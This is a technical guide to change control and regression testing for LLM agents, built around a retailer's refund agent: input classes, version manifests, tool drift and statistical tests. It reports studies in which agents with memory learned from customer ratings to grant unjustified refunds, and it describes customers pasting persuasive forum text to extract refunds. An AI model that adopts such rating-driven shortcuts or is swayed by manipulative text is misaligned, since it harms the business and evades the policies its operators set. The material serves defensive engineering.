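Biswas and colleagues give the example of a support agent called Alice, which starts with a system prompt and the company's policies. After thousands of conversations, it begins to offer partial refunds and goodwill gestures that please customers but depart from the approved guidelines. Biswas and colleagues would save versions of the agent's accumulated experience, rather than treat these departures as anomalies, so that staff could replay it and see how the habit arose.

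A retailer that wants its agent to learn needs something like this, because freezing the memory would also stop the agent from improving. But studying the agent's history afterwards does not recover money already paid out in unapproved refunds. Biswas and colleagues suggest simulations that could test the framework but have not yet run them.

A single agent can use several of these approaches, but the operator has to decide which to apply to each input. Fixed revisions suit the system prompt, snapshots suit memory, and action checks suit messages that nobody can review in advance.

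### Four questions and three classes

An operator can sort inputs by asking four questions about each kind:

1. Does it persist after the conversation ends?
2. Whom can it affect?
3. Who had authority to supply it?
4. Did the evaluation cover inputs of this kind?

Persistence and reach determine how much harm an input can do before somebody notices.

Authority depends on the subject as well as the person. A help-page author may be allowed to change a shop's opening hours but not the returns period. A customer may decide how the retailer should contact them but not what refunds they are due. In a live conversation, the operator has to assume some customers will claim authority they lack, so the limits on the agent's actions must hold whatever the message contains. Authority matters more when text will persist, because the agent may later treat it as established fact.

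Operators can most easily be too generous when judging whether existing tests cover an input. CrowdStrike had tested rules of the type that failed, but only with a wildcard in the last field. Likewise, a retailer that has tested its agent with changed opening hours has not tested it with changed refund terms, although both appear on help pages. The operator should define each kind of input by what the tests included. By that standard, no evaluation covers "edits to the system prompt" as a kind, because a small change of wording can have effects that earlier tests did not reveal.

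The answers lead to three classes:

| Class | Which inputs belong to it | What the operator does | Examples from the refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individually approved change | Those that persist, where the supplier lacked authority or the evaluation did not cover the kind | Tests and approves each one before it takes effect, or refuses it | A new system prompt, different refund terms |
| Pre-approved kind of change | Those that persist, where the supplier had authority and the evaluation covered the kind | Approves the kind once, with limits, and has software check and record each instance | New opening hours, a customer's preferred contact method |
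| Ordinary input | Those that end with the conversation and affect only that conversation | Admits them without review and limits what the agent can do | A customer's message, the order system's reply |

Inputs that affect more people need more careful approval. A pre-approved edit to a page that thousands of customers see should have tighter limits, and perhaps a staged release, while a preference stored for one customer may need only an automatic format check.

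An input can be temporary and still fall outside what was evaluated, as when a customer sends a retailer a photograph of a broken kettle but the evaluation covered only text. Approving the photograph individually would achieve little, because it is used only in that conversation. The change to handle is the retailer's decision to accept photographs. Until someone has tested and approved that change, the harness should pass conversations with photographs to staff.

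Ordinary inputs need firm limits, such as the cap on refunds and the required order lookup, because nobody reviews them. Nannini and colleagues also describe a "rule of 2" from the Spanish data protection authority's guidance of February 2026, which says an agent should have human oversight if it processes untrusted input, accesses sensitive data and takes autonomous action affecting individuals. The refund agent may well do all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. One remedy is to have staff approve refunds above a certain amount.

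The resulting workload is manageable. Suppose 10 of the 40 daily page edits need individual approval, at half an hour each, and 2% of conversations lead to a refund that staff must approve, at three minutes each. The edits would take 5 hours a day and the 400 refunds would take 20. Staff would spend 25 hours a day on approvals, compared with 10,000 if they reviewed every input.

### When an ordinary input becomes a change

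An ordinary input becomes a change when it is stored where later conversations can use it. The agent may save a customer's remark to memory, or an employee may copy a customer's email into a document that the agent searches. The same words may then reach other people.

Some products let users create configuration. *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) describes task specifications that extend the base system prompt and that users write and refine over several sessions. Anyone who can write one can therefore add to the agent's standing instructions.

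Other stored text looks harmless because it contains no instruction, so a reviewer looking for planted commands would find none. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a test case about an employee called Marcus. The agent's memory describes him as someone who takes the "direct route" in life and considers reviews of his work a waste of time. When Marcus asks for help releasing software, the test checks whether the agent lets these traits affect the settings it chooses. A biased agent would choose a direct release over a phased one and skip the check before deployment.

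An experiment with refunds provides the clearest evidence for controlling what an agent stores. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that used Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, and remembered its past actions and their ratings. They gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request, received a high rating and then adopted the rule of thumb that refunds earn high ratings. The exact timing is uncertain because each check had only ten questions, but the cause is plausible. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which an agent stores well-rated interactions, retrieves them for similar requests and comes to treat what worked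 in one case as a general strategy.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* also reports a more controlled test of seven models on 40 hand-written cases, with past actions and feedback in memory. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the interests of users or the business. Without the memory, no model did so. Telling the models to treat memories as references and make their own decisions lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is still far too high for an agent that issues refunds.

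A larger test suggests that feedback has a considerable effect on how safely agents behave. *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave agents memories that mixed correct and misleading entries, then stored each response over three rounds. When a simulated user rewarded risky shortcuts on tasks with tools, DeepSeek-V3.2 behaved unsafely in 73.5% of cases in the first round and 94.0% in the third. Without that feedback, the rate rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The rates were high from the start because Xie and colleagues had planted the misleading entries, so the figures don't predict how often a normal memory leads to unsafe behavior.

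They also compared two defences. On questions without tools, Qwen3-235B gave unsafe answers in 76.9% of first-round cases. Safety instructions in the system prompt lowered this to 49.1%, and adding a tool for correcting memories lowered it to 20.4%. On the tasks with tools, both defences together lowered the rate only from 77.1% to 69.5%. A retailer therefore can't rely on the agent to recognise a bad memory, and should control what the agent may write to memory.

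The harness can do this by intercepting each write and applying the four questions again, to the text being stored. If one conversation in ten produces a memory entry, the agent writes 2,000 entries a day, and a reviewer would need 33 hours to read them at one minute each. The retailer can avoid most of that work by restricting memory to a few fields, such as "preferred contact method", with a list of allowed values that software can check. Free text about how to handle requests should wait for individual approval, and the agent should never turn customers' ratings into general lessons without that approval.

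Deletions need the same treatment. If an author removes the page that limits refunds on opened goods, the agent may answer the next question from a general page with more generous terms.

### Six cases

The table applies the four questions to six events at the retailer.

| Event | Persists? | Whom it can affect | Authority? | Covered by the evaluation? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An author corrects a shop's opening hours | Yes | Many customers | Yes | Yes | Pre-approved kind |
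| The payment supplier rewrites the refund tool's description | Yes | All customers | Not over the retailer's agent | No | Individually approved |
| A customer asks the agent to remember two wishes: "email me" and "always refund me without questions" | Yes | One customer | Over the first only | The first only | Pre-approved kind for the first; refuse the second |
| The agent writes a shared note that refunds without receipts earn high ratings | Yes | All customers | No | No | Individually approved |
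| A customer writes in Welsh, but the evaluation used only English | No | One customer | Yes | No | Ordinary, once the retailer has approved the language |
| Hundreds of customers paste the same persuasive text from a forum | Not in the retailer's systems | One customer per message | Yes | Yes | Ordinary |

An author can publish an edit to the opening hours immediately if software confirms that the edit changes nothing else. If the author also adds "late returns accepted on Sundays", the edit concerns refund terms and needs individual approval.

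For the retailer, the new wording of the tool description is a new instruction to the model about when to issue refunds, even though the supplier may regard it as better documentation. The harness should keep using the old description until staff have tested the new one.

When a customer states an email preference and makes a demand about refunds in the same message, a rule based only on the source of the text would store both or neither. The harness should save the email preference in its field and discard the refund demand, because the agent might otherwise read the demand months later as an agreement with the retailer.

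If the agent acts on its note, the retailer in effect has a new refund policy that no manager chose, even if the ratings are genuine and the note describes them correctly. Someone responsible for refunds should decide whether to adopt the policy.

The agent might answer well in Welsh, but the retailer has no evidence that it does. The retailer has good reason to test this soon, because until then Welsh speakers have to wait for a member of staff while English speakers get an answer at once.

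Suppose the forum text tells a moving story about a faulty gift, and the agent responds by granting refunds it would normally refuse. In one day, 500 customers use the text and receive $40 each. The agent looks up every order, and no refund exceeds the price paid, so every check passes. The procedure treats each message as an ordinary input, so there is no change request to review. Yet the retailer has lost $20,000, much as if somebody had loosened the refund rules in the system prompt.

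The persistence question misses this because the text persists on the forum, outside the retailer's systems. Classing the messages as changes would not help, since the retailer did not make them and cannot withdraw them. The retailer could require staff to approve each refund once the daily total passes a set limit, which would reduce its losses before someone notices a popular text. It could also require a photograph of the fault before the refund tool pays. Either measure would change the agent's configuration and need individual approval, and the second would also require testing the agent with photographs.

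## Versioning prompts, tools, retrieved documents and memory

Once the retailer has decided which inputs to control, it needs to know which version of each the agent is using. Staff can't test or restore "the new prompt" if somebody has since corrected a sentence in it, or if a supplier changed one of the tools in the same week.

### The manifest

A manifest is a machine-readable list of the exact versions of every component in a baseline. For most components it also holds a digest, a short code that software computes from the content to check that nobody has altered it. The refund agent's manifest might contain these entries:

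| Component | Version | What the digest covers | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's dated identifier | No digest, because the supplier keeps the weights | Head of engineering |
| Sampling settings | 5 | Temperature and maximum length | Head of engineering |
| System prompt | 42 | The full text | Refunds manager |
| Tool descriptions | One version for each of the 12 | Names, purposes and arguments | Refunds manager |
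| Tool permissions | 9 | Permitted tools, refund cap, required order lookup | Payments manager |
| Assembly code | 3.7 | The source code | Head of engineering |
| Document index | Update rules 4, with the evaluated snapshot | The rules, and a list of pages with a digest for each | Help-page editor |
| Embedding model | 2 | The weights, which the retailer hosts | Search engineer |
| Memory rules | 6 | Permitted fields and values | Customer data manager |
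| Safety filters | 3 | Blocked content and thresholds | Head of safety |

The embedding model turns each passage and query into a list of numbers, and the search finds passages whose numbers are close to the query's. Numbers from different embedding models are not comparable, so replacing the model means recomputing the whole index.

Tool descriptions and permissions have separate entries because the code enforces only the permissions. Each entry's owner should be able to judge its content. An engineer may not notice that a new sentence in the prompt extends the returns period, but the refunds manager should.

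The retailer evaluated the agent's components together, so it needs one manifest for the whole agent. Prompt 42 may work well with today's tool descriptions but badly with next month's. Quessada-Vial compares five platforms for operating language-model applications, including LangSmith and Langfuse. All five keep versions of prompts, but none has a built-in way to set a baseline for the complete configuration.

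### Digests and immutable versions

SHA-256, a hash function, turns text of any length into a 64-character digest. The same text always gives the same digest, and a small edit gives a completely different one. For example, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the digest of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 digest.

The retailer can also compute one digest for the whole baseline. If $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the digests of the components, in a fixed order, and $H$ is the hash function, then

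$$D = H(d_1 \,\|\, d_2 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, d_n)$$

where $\|$ means joining the digests end to end. For the hosted model, the software hashes the identifier instead of the weights. A change to any entry changes $D$, so the harness can attach this one code to each response rather than listing every version.

Digests work best when versions are immutable, meaning that nobody may edit a version after it receives a number. Correcting a typo in prompt 42 therefore creates prompt 43. Without that rule, two different texts could both carry the number 42, and test results for one might be mistaken for results of the other. The harness can enforce the rule by recomputing each digest at startup and stopping if one doesn't match the manifest. This protects against unauthorised edits only if the people who can edit the prompt cannot also edit the manifest.

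Two settings files that hold the same values in a different order would have different digests, so Quessada-Vial's software puts content into a standard form before hashing it. The retailer should hash prompts exactly as the model receives them, without removing extra spaces or symbols, because even those can affect a model's answers.

### Tracing the effects of one change

A manifest lists components but does not show which of them depend on one another. Agentic Configuration Management, the framework Quessada-Vial proposes, adds those links. Each item has a permanent identity and a series of immutable revisions, and each revision holds its content, a digest and a record of where it came from. It also has five states:

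- Lifecycle: how far the revision has progressed from draft to validated, approved, released, deprecated and archived. It can never move backwards, so a retailer that wanted to return to a deprecated prompt would have to reissue the text as a new revision.
- Quality: whether the revision passes its own checks.
- Assurance: whether the required evidence is complete.
- Impact: whether a change has affected the revision.
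- Eligibility: whether the organisation may use it, given the other four.

Suppose the retailer replaces its embedding model. A small part of its dependency graph might look like this, with each arrow pointing to the item that depends on the one before it:

- embedding model → document index → refund agent → returns workflow
- system prompt → refund agent
- refund agent → monthly report

Every type of link has a policy. "Blocking" and "warning" links pass an impact on, while "informational" links and those marked "none" do not. Here the link to the monthly report is informational and the others are blocking. The impact state has three levels, in the order None < Local < Propagated. Software starts by marking the changed item Local and everything else None, then repeatedly updates each item $v$:

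$$I_{k+1}(v) = \max\Bigl(I_0(v),\; \max_{u \to v}\, \tau_{uv}\bigl(I_k(u)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

$I_k(v)$ is the state of item $v$ after $k$ rounds, and $\tau_{uv}$ is the effect passed along the link from $u$ to $v$. In this example, $\tau_{uv}$ gives Propagated if the link is blocking and $u$ has any impact, and None otherwise.

| Round | Embedding model | Document index | Refund agent | Returns workflow | System prompt | Monthly report |
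|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Local | None | None | None | None | None |
| 1 | Local | Propagated | None | None | None | None |
| 2 | Local | Propagated | Propagated | None | None | None |
| 3 | Local | Propagated | Propagated | Propagated | None | None |

A fourth round changes nothing, so the process ends. It always ends, because there are finitely many items and their states can only rise. The retailer now knows to reassess the index, the agent and the workflow, although all three may still work. Checking only the embedding model's direct dependents would have missed the agent and the workflow.

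Quessada-Vial tested this on a graph of 13 items and 18 links by changing a shared model. Checking only direct dependents found six of the nine affected items, while full propagation found all nine. A person who followed every link would have found the same nine. In a separate test on 11 items, small changes reached two items and a model change reached five. Quessada-Vial also ran 27 scenarios in each of three agent frameworks, and the results were as expected.

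These tests show that the software follows its own rules. They are weak evidence that it would find every affected component in a real company, because Quessada-Vial wrote both the scenarios and the expected results and did not test the software in industry. The framework also does not yet cover managing long-term memory.

Propagation follows only recorded links. If the system prompt repeats the 30-day limit from the returns page and nobody has linked the two, an edit to the page will not flag the prompt. The graph may also add little for a single agent, since almost every component feeds into that agent and so almost every change will flag it. It would be more useful to a retailer with 30 agents that share some of their tools and documents.

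### Prompts in source code or in a registry

Many developers write prompts directly into their program. *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) reports that a GitHub search for two common ways of doing this in Python found matching files in 51,393 repositories. A single commit can then contain both the prompt and the code that uses it, and a change to the prompt takes effect only when somebody deploys the program. One drawback, according to *AgentSPEX* (2026), is that switching to a new model may require coordinated edits to prompts and code when the two are closely mixed.

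The alternative is a registry, a separate store from which the harness fetches prompts while the agent is running. The French AI company Mistral argues for one in *Version control for prompts & skills in Studio* (2026). Mistral acknowledges that many companies already track their prompts in code. But it argues that the people who set the policy and wording do not work in the code, so they need an engineer for every edit and must wait for a software build to see the result. In Mistral's registry, each prompt has fixed versions, an owner and a log of changes. A label such as "Production" marks the version in use, and promoting a version can still trigger a company's usual tests.

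Amazon Web Services (AWS) also favours registries. Its *Prompt and configuration lifecycle management* ranks organisations on five levels. At the lowest, they embed prompts in code or maintain them by hand, without evaluation or version history. At the second level they use a versioned store and peer review, and at the third a prompt must pass automated evaluation and an approval gate before it becomes active. Both companies sell registries, so their documents are evidence of what customers can buy rather than of how well it works. The AWS ranking also combines where prompts are stored with how changes to them are controlled, although a team that keeps prompts in code can still have version history, peer review and automated tests.

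The main risk of a registry comes from its labels. If the harness requests whichever prompt is labelled "Production", anyone who moves the label changes the agent's instructions in every new conversation, without a software release. The manifest should therefore name prompt 42 rather than the label, and the retailer should treat moving the label as a change to the system prompt. It should also limit who can move the label, since unauthorised prompt edits can happen even at a large AI company, as they did at xAI with its chatbot Grok.

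Some designs let software alter the prompt during use. *Making Prompts First-Class Citizens for Adaptive LLM Pipelines* (Çetintemel, Raghavan and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that refine the prompt when a condition holds. In its example, a system summarises a patient's medication, and a rule adds a check for drug interactions when the patient is staying in hospital. Other rules can act after the model has answered, for example when a second model judges the summary incomplete. The design keeps each prompt's history. The results so far are preliminary.

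For change control, it matters most whether staff can know the prompt's final text in advance. A rule that adds an approved paragraph for hospital patients produces two possible prompts, and staff can test both. If a rule has a model rewrite the instructions, nobody has approved the result. The retailer could save these rewrites as proposals and test them before using them in any customer's conversation.

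### Components that keep changing

The retailer has three levels of control over a component that changes. It can pin the component, which means using one version until it decides to switch. It can take a snapshot, which is a saved copy of something that keeps changing. If it can do neither, it can only record what the agent received.

#### Tool descriptions from third parties

The retailer can pin a tool's description, but it often can't pin the tool's behavior and can only record it. Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard in which a supplier's server sends the agent a list of its tools with descriptions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) followed MCP servers across their releases and found that 32.5% of the initial tools had changed by the latest version and another 22.1% had been withdrawn.

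A supplier's version number may not reveal such changes. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of MCP servers, the protocol's registry does not version tool definitions. Among servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier.

The harness needs its own saved copy of the description that staff approved to keep using it. OpenAI similarly locks the names and descriptions of an outside app's tools once the app is published in ChatGPT, and requires a new review for any change, according to guidelines that a developer quotes in the forum thread *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. But the tool calls still go to the developer's live server, according to a reply, apparently from OpenAI staff, in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission*.

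Changing the version of a live server can change what an existing call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If an agent creates a repository and supplies only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. An agent that relies on the newer default could therefore publish private code if its call reaches a server running version 1.3. Explicitly requesting a private repository avoided the problem. Likewise, the refund agent should state the amount in every refund call, in case the payment supplier changes the default from the item's price to the order total.

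If the retailer runs the tool's server itself, it can pin the software too. Even then, *ProbeID* (2026) warns that "A pinned version does not pin behavior", because a tool may depend on data that changes. The researchers sent the same requests to 59 tools a day apart. Answers from four tools differed by more than their usual variation, though three of those tools belonged to a weather service, whose answers are expected to change.

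#### Live web search

The retailer can only record what a live web search returns, because other people control both the pages and the ranking. *ProbeID* sent each request three times in its first round of testing, and one documentation server ranked its search results differently between calls. The server for the search engine DuckDuckGo gave consistent results, but three calls cannot show whether it would return the same results next week.

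The harness should save the text of every page the model reads, with a digest, since the page may be gone by the time somebody investigates. The retailer can also pin the list of websites the agent may use. If the agent needs only manufacturers' warranty pages, the retailer could copy those into its own index each night. This would replace the live search with a snapshot and let staff check the pages before the agent uses them.

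#### Indexes that update every hour

Snapshots of an hourly index take little storage if the retailer stores each version of a page only once. If the index covers 5,000 pages, a snapshot can be a list of 5,000 32-byte digests, which takes 160 kilobytes. Taking 24 snapshots a day uses about 1.4 gigabytes a year, plus the text of the 40 pages that authors edit daily.

To rebuild an old index from its list, staff need the same embedding model and the same rules for dividing pages into passages. Even then, the rebuilt index may rank similar passages differently, because many search programs trade some accuracy for speed. This is another reason to record the passages the agent retrieved.

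The manifest names the snapshot the retailer used in its evaluation. Later snapshots need their own identifiers, or the baseline would change 24 times a day. After 30 days, the current index could differ from the evaluated one by 1,200 page edits that were approved individually but never tested together. That could matter, since *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) lists refreshed indexes among the changes that can lead a support agent to give outdated guidance.

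An update can also arrive mid-conversation. If the retailer changes its refund terms at 15:00, a customer who began at 14:58 might get two different answers. The harness can prevent this by using the same snapshot until the conversation ends, unless an author marks a correction as urgent.

#### Memory for each customer

The retailer can pin the rules for memory and take snapshots of its contents, but a daily snapshot would miss entries that the agent writes and replaces on the same day. Logging every write and deletion in order is better, because staff can replay the log to see what the agent's memory held about a customer at any moment. At 2,000 entries a day, the log would grow by only 730,000 entries a year.

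The agent should not search this log. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) describes tests of what happens to an agent's memory as facts are revised. With a simple search-based memory, the agent became worse at giving the current value once a fact had more versions than a single search returned. The retailer should give the agent only the customer's current preference and keep the old ones elsewhere. The paper also measures how many stored facts are lost when a different model takes over an existing memory, so a dependency graph should link memory to the model that maintains it.

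Immutable records can conflict with a customer's legal right to have personal data erased. Deleting the text but keeping its digest may not be enough. If the only permitted values are "email" and "phone", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the stored digest. The retailer should delete the digest too, and keep only a note that it erased an entry.

#### Hosted models

The retailer can pin a hosted model only as far as the supplier allows. Some suppliers offer both a general name that moves to each new version and a dated name that stays with one version. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent called Zara that interviews job applicants for the recruitment firm micro1. Its models ran under fixed version names, so three public launches by the supplier between April and July 2026 changed nothing in production.

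The firm's own releases did change the agent. One in April combined a new voice model, new speech software and a large rewrite of the prompt. A manifest would have listed all three changes, but if interviews had become worse afterwards, it could not have shown which of them was responsible.

If the model version isn't fixed, an agent's behavior can change even when its operator changes nothing. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports interviews with developers who experienced this, one of whom said that a new model version may cause the whole system to "regress or improve". Even an improvement can create work, because rules that compensated for the old model's weaknesses may no longer be needed.

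Even with a dated name, the retailer has to trust the supplier not to change the model, because it cannot hash weights it does not have. It can record any version identifier the supplier returns with each response, and regularly repeat a fixed set of questions to look for changes in the answers. If the retailer runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can hash the weights and keep them for as long as it likes. A supplier will probably retire a hosted version eventually, so pinning one gives the retailer time to test its replacement.

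### What developers record, and what regulators ask for

Developers often change prompts without explaining why. In *Prompting in the Wild*, Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024) studied 1,262 prompt changes in 243 open-source projects. Developers mostly added or altered instructions, and only 8.8% of the edits were removals. Of the 931 commits that changed a prompt, 204 mentioned the change in the commit message. Most of those messages were as vague as "Update prompts", and only 62, or 7% of all 931, gave any detail. Version control preserved the old and new texts, but a later reader would often have had to guess the reason for an edit.

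Some edits made prompts contradict themselves. One prompt asked for chapters of "a meaningful length and not short", and a developer later added "Keep it short!" Tafreshipour and colleagues confirmed 15 such inconsistencies, about 1% of the changes, though they checked by hand only the 205 changes that a language model had flagged. The projects were public and written in Python, and companies with formal change control may keep better records.

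Some large commercial prompts also change by thousands of words per release, according to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026), which analysed 407 system prompts from 62 suppliers. About 58% of the words concerned tools and procedures and about 5% concerned safety, so the paper compares the prompts to configuration files. Most of the prompts were leaked or reconstructed, and the software that sorted the text was only roughly accurate.

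Patsakis and colleagues compared five of Anthropic's published system prompts with leaked versions for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, and most of the extra material was about tools. If the leaks are genuine, anyone who tracked only the published prompts would have missed most of the instructions.

Regulators have begun to treat prompt text as evidence about a system. Neumann and colleagues found eight policy documents that address system prompts. A US executive order of July 2025 lets companies that sell language models to the government disclose the system prompt as evidence of political neutrality. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI expects evaluators to receive the system prompt, but does not require companies to version it, log changes or re-evaluate the model after an edit. Australia's Digital Transformation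 Agency does apply change control to models, prompts and data sets in one trial.

Neumann and colleagues warn that relying on a prompt's text can create a "false sense of control", because the text shows what its author intended, not how the model behaves. They recommend that developers version and document prompt changes and test their effects.

Few of the projects that Tafreshipour and colleagues studied could have followed that advice. They tried to test documented prompt changes in 101 projects, but only seven had suitable test cases or example inputs. The model's responses changed as the developer intended in four of those projects, did not change in two, and changed in an unintended way in one. Seven projects are too few to estimate how often prompt edits fail, but in three of them the developer's description of the change would have misled anyone who relied on it.

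## Testing a change for behavioural regressions

A behavioural regression is a fall in the quality or safety of a system's behaviour after a change. Suppose the refunds manager creates prompt 43 by adding a sentence to prompt 42 that tells the agent to apologise before it gives a decision. The apology may be harmless, or it may make the agent more willing to pay refunds it should refuse. One conversation with each prompt would show very little, because the agent's responses vary even when nothing has changed.

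### Cases, graders and runs

A regression test has five steps:

1. Choose a set of cases, such as past refund requests.
2. Define graders, which decide whether each response is acceptable.
3. Run the old and new versions repeatedly on the cases.
4. Compare how often each version passes.
5. Accept the change, reject it or collect more evidence, using limits that staff set before they saw the results.

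The test cases should stay the same from one run to the next. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a small frozen set that covers a system's main tasks and earlier failures, with checks on facts, policy, privacy and bias. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) suggests that experts in a particular business review a sample of the agent's trajectories (records of its reasoning, tool calls and results) to find the failures that matter most in that business.

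The retailer needs a random sample of recent conversations to estimate how a change would affect ordinary customers. It also needs hand-picked cases for rare situations where mistakes are costly, such as a purchase made 31 days ago under a 30-day limit. Staff should report the two pass rates separately, because the hand-picked cases are harder than ordinary conversations.

Prompt 43 will change the wording of almost every reply by design, so graders should look for broken rules rather than differences from the old text. Software can check whether the agent looked up the order and paid the right amount, but a person or another model has to judge whether the apology sounds sincere.

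Both versions should run during the same hours, in random order, with a simulated payment tool so that no test pays out real money. Reusing old results for prompt 42 would save the retailer half the cost, but if the supplier has changed the hosted model since those results were collected, staff might blame the new prompt for effects of the supplier's change.

### How large a fall, and how many runs

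Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, proposes a rule for deciding whether an agent has become worse. It uses a p-value, the probability of seeing a fall at least this large if the new version were no worse than the old one. It also uses $\delta$, the smallest fall that the operator considers important. The test has three possible verdicts:

- Fail: the p-value is below a set limit, such as 5%, and the observed fall is at least $\delta$.
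- Pass: the p-value is not below the limit, and the test had enough runs to have a good chance of detecting a fall of $\delta$.
- Inconclusive: anything else.

A change fails only if the drop in pass rate is both statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. If prompt 42 passes 9 runs out of 10 and prompt 43 passes 7, the pass rate falls by 20 percentage points, but the p-value is about 0.29, so the drop could easily be chance. With 100,000 runs of each prompt, a drop of half a percentage point would be statistically significant but might not be worth delaying a useful change.

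The rule gives a verdict of "inconclusive" when a fall is statistically clear but smaller than $\delta$, even though more runs would only confirm the small fall. A retailer using the rule should let the refunds manager accept such a fall and record the reason.

Bhardwaj gives this formula for the number of runs that each version needs:

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c)\bigr]}{\delta^2}$$

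Here $p_b$ is the old version's true pass rate, $p_c = p_b - \delta$ is the new one's, $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and $\beta$ is the accepted risk of missing a fall of $\delta$, so the test's power is $1 - \beta$. The $z$ values come from the standard normal distribution. For a 5% one-sided risk of a false alarm and 80% power, they are 1.645 and 0.842, and the square of their sum is 6.18.

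If prompt 42 passes 90% of the time, detecting a 10-point fall takes

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.09 + 0.16)}{0.10^2} \approx 155$$

runs of each prompt. Detecting a 3-point fall takes

$$n = \frac{6.18 \times (0.09 + 0.1131)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}396$$

The number rises so steeply because the formula divides by the square of the fall. The retailer may well need the larger test, because a 3-point fall would affect about 600 of its 20,000 daily conversations.

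These numbers give 80% power for the p-value condition alone. If the true fall is exactly 10 points and the retailer runs each prompt 155 times, the observed fall will be below 10 points about half the time, so a rule that also requires an observed fall of 10 points will miss about half of such regressions. The chance of meeting both conditions can't exceed the chance of meeting the harder one, which contradicts Bhardwaj's argument that the combined rule keeps its planned power. The retailer can avoid this loss of power by planning the test for a 10-point fall and setting the practical limit at 5 points. With 155 runs, a fall needs to be about 6.6 points to be statistically significant, so any significant fall will also pass the 5-point limit and the power stays near 80%.

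#### Stopping early and testing many things

A sequential test can reduce the number of runs when the operator has a fixed standard to meet. Bhardwaj adapts one that the statistician Abraham Wald published in the 1940s. After each run, software updates a score that compares how well two pass rates, such as 90% and 80%, explain the results so far. Testing stops when the score crosses an upper or lower limit. With the error rates used above, 14 passes in a row are enough to accept the new version, and four failures in a row are enough to reject it. On average, the test takes about 37 runs if the true rate is 90% and 43 if it is 80%. The limits account for checking after every run. Staff who instead check an ordinary p-value after every run, and stop when it drops below 5%, will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

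Testing many things at once also produces false alarms. If the retailer tests 50 kinds of request separately at the 5% level, a harmless change has a 92% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent. Bhardwaj uses the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which compares the smallest of the 50 p-values with 0.1%, the next with 5% divided by 49, and so on. Stricter limits require more runs, so testing a few broad groups of requests is better than testing 50 narrow ones. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for a complex agent, at $5 to $15 per run.

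#### AgentAssay's experiments

Bhardwaj tested AgentAssay in 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of agent (shopping, customer support and programming). The trials cost $227 in total. The sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. However, the agents in this comparison passed every run, and such a test accepts a version soonest when no run fails. A good agent that sometimes fails would need more runs to be accepted.

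AgentAssay also reduces each trajectory to a "fingerprint" of 14 numbers, such as how often the agent called each tool and how long its answer was. A statistical test then compares the fingerprints of two versions. Bhardwaj reports that this test had 86% power where pass rates had none. But the experiments contained no deliberate regressions, and every run passed, so there was no fall in the pass rate to detect. Some of the differences in fingerprints could have been false alarms. The paper also gives the same method's power as 86% in one place and 79% in another.

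The claim that the full system costs nothing to run does not hold for a new prompt, because the system analyses trajectories already on record and, as Bhardwaj acknowledges, a new prompt has none. These experiments do not show how well AgentAssay finds real regressions, though the sample-size formula is standard statistics and does not depend on the experiments.

### Running both versions on the same cases

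The formula above assumes that each version handles a different sample of cases. If both handle the same cases, the retailer can ignore much of the variation in difficulty. Suppose each prompt handles the same 100 requests once:

| | Prompt 43 passes | Prompt 43 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompt 42 passes** | 80 | 10 |
| **Prompt 42 fails** | 2 | 8 |

The pass rate falls from 90% to 82%. Only the 12 requests with different results help show whether prompt 43 is worse. If it were no worse, each would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of ten or more going against prompt 43 would then be 79 in 4,096, or about 1.9%. Treating the two pass rates as separate samples would have given a p-value just over 5%, and the retailer might have missed the regression.

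This is a one-sided version of McNemar's test. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied it to models compressed to make them cheaper to run. On about 20,000 benchmark questions, it detected a fall in accuracy of only 0.3 points. They also repeated the benchmarks after changes that should have had no effect, such as moving the model to different hardware or running it again. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse, with no significant fall in accuracy. The number of changed results is therefore a poor test by itself. Two compressed versions of Llama 3.1 8B each changed about 9% of results, but only one had become less accurate.

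How much pairing saves depends on how strongly the two versions' results are correlated. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, replaces the bracket in the sample-size formula with

$$p_b(1-p_b) + p_c(1-p_c) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_b(1-p_b)\,p_c(1-p_c)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, which is 1 only if both versions pass and fail exactly the same cases. The table uses the same error rates as before and a correlation of 0.5.

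| True fall from 90% | Separate cases, runs per version | Same cases, runs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 155 | 81 |
| 5 points | 538 | 273 |
| 3 points | 1,396 | 703 |

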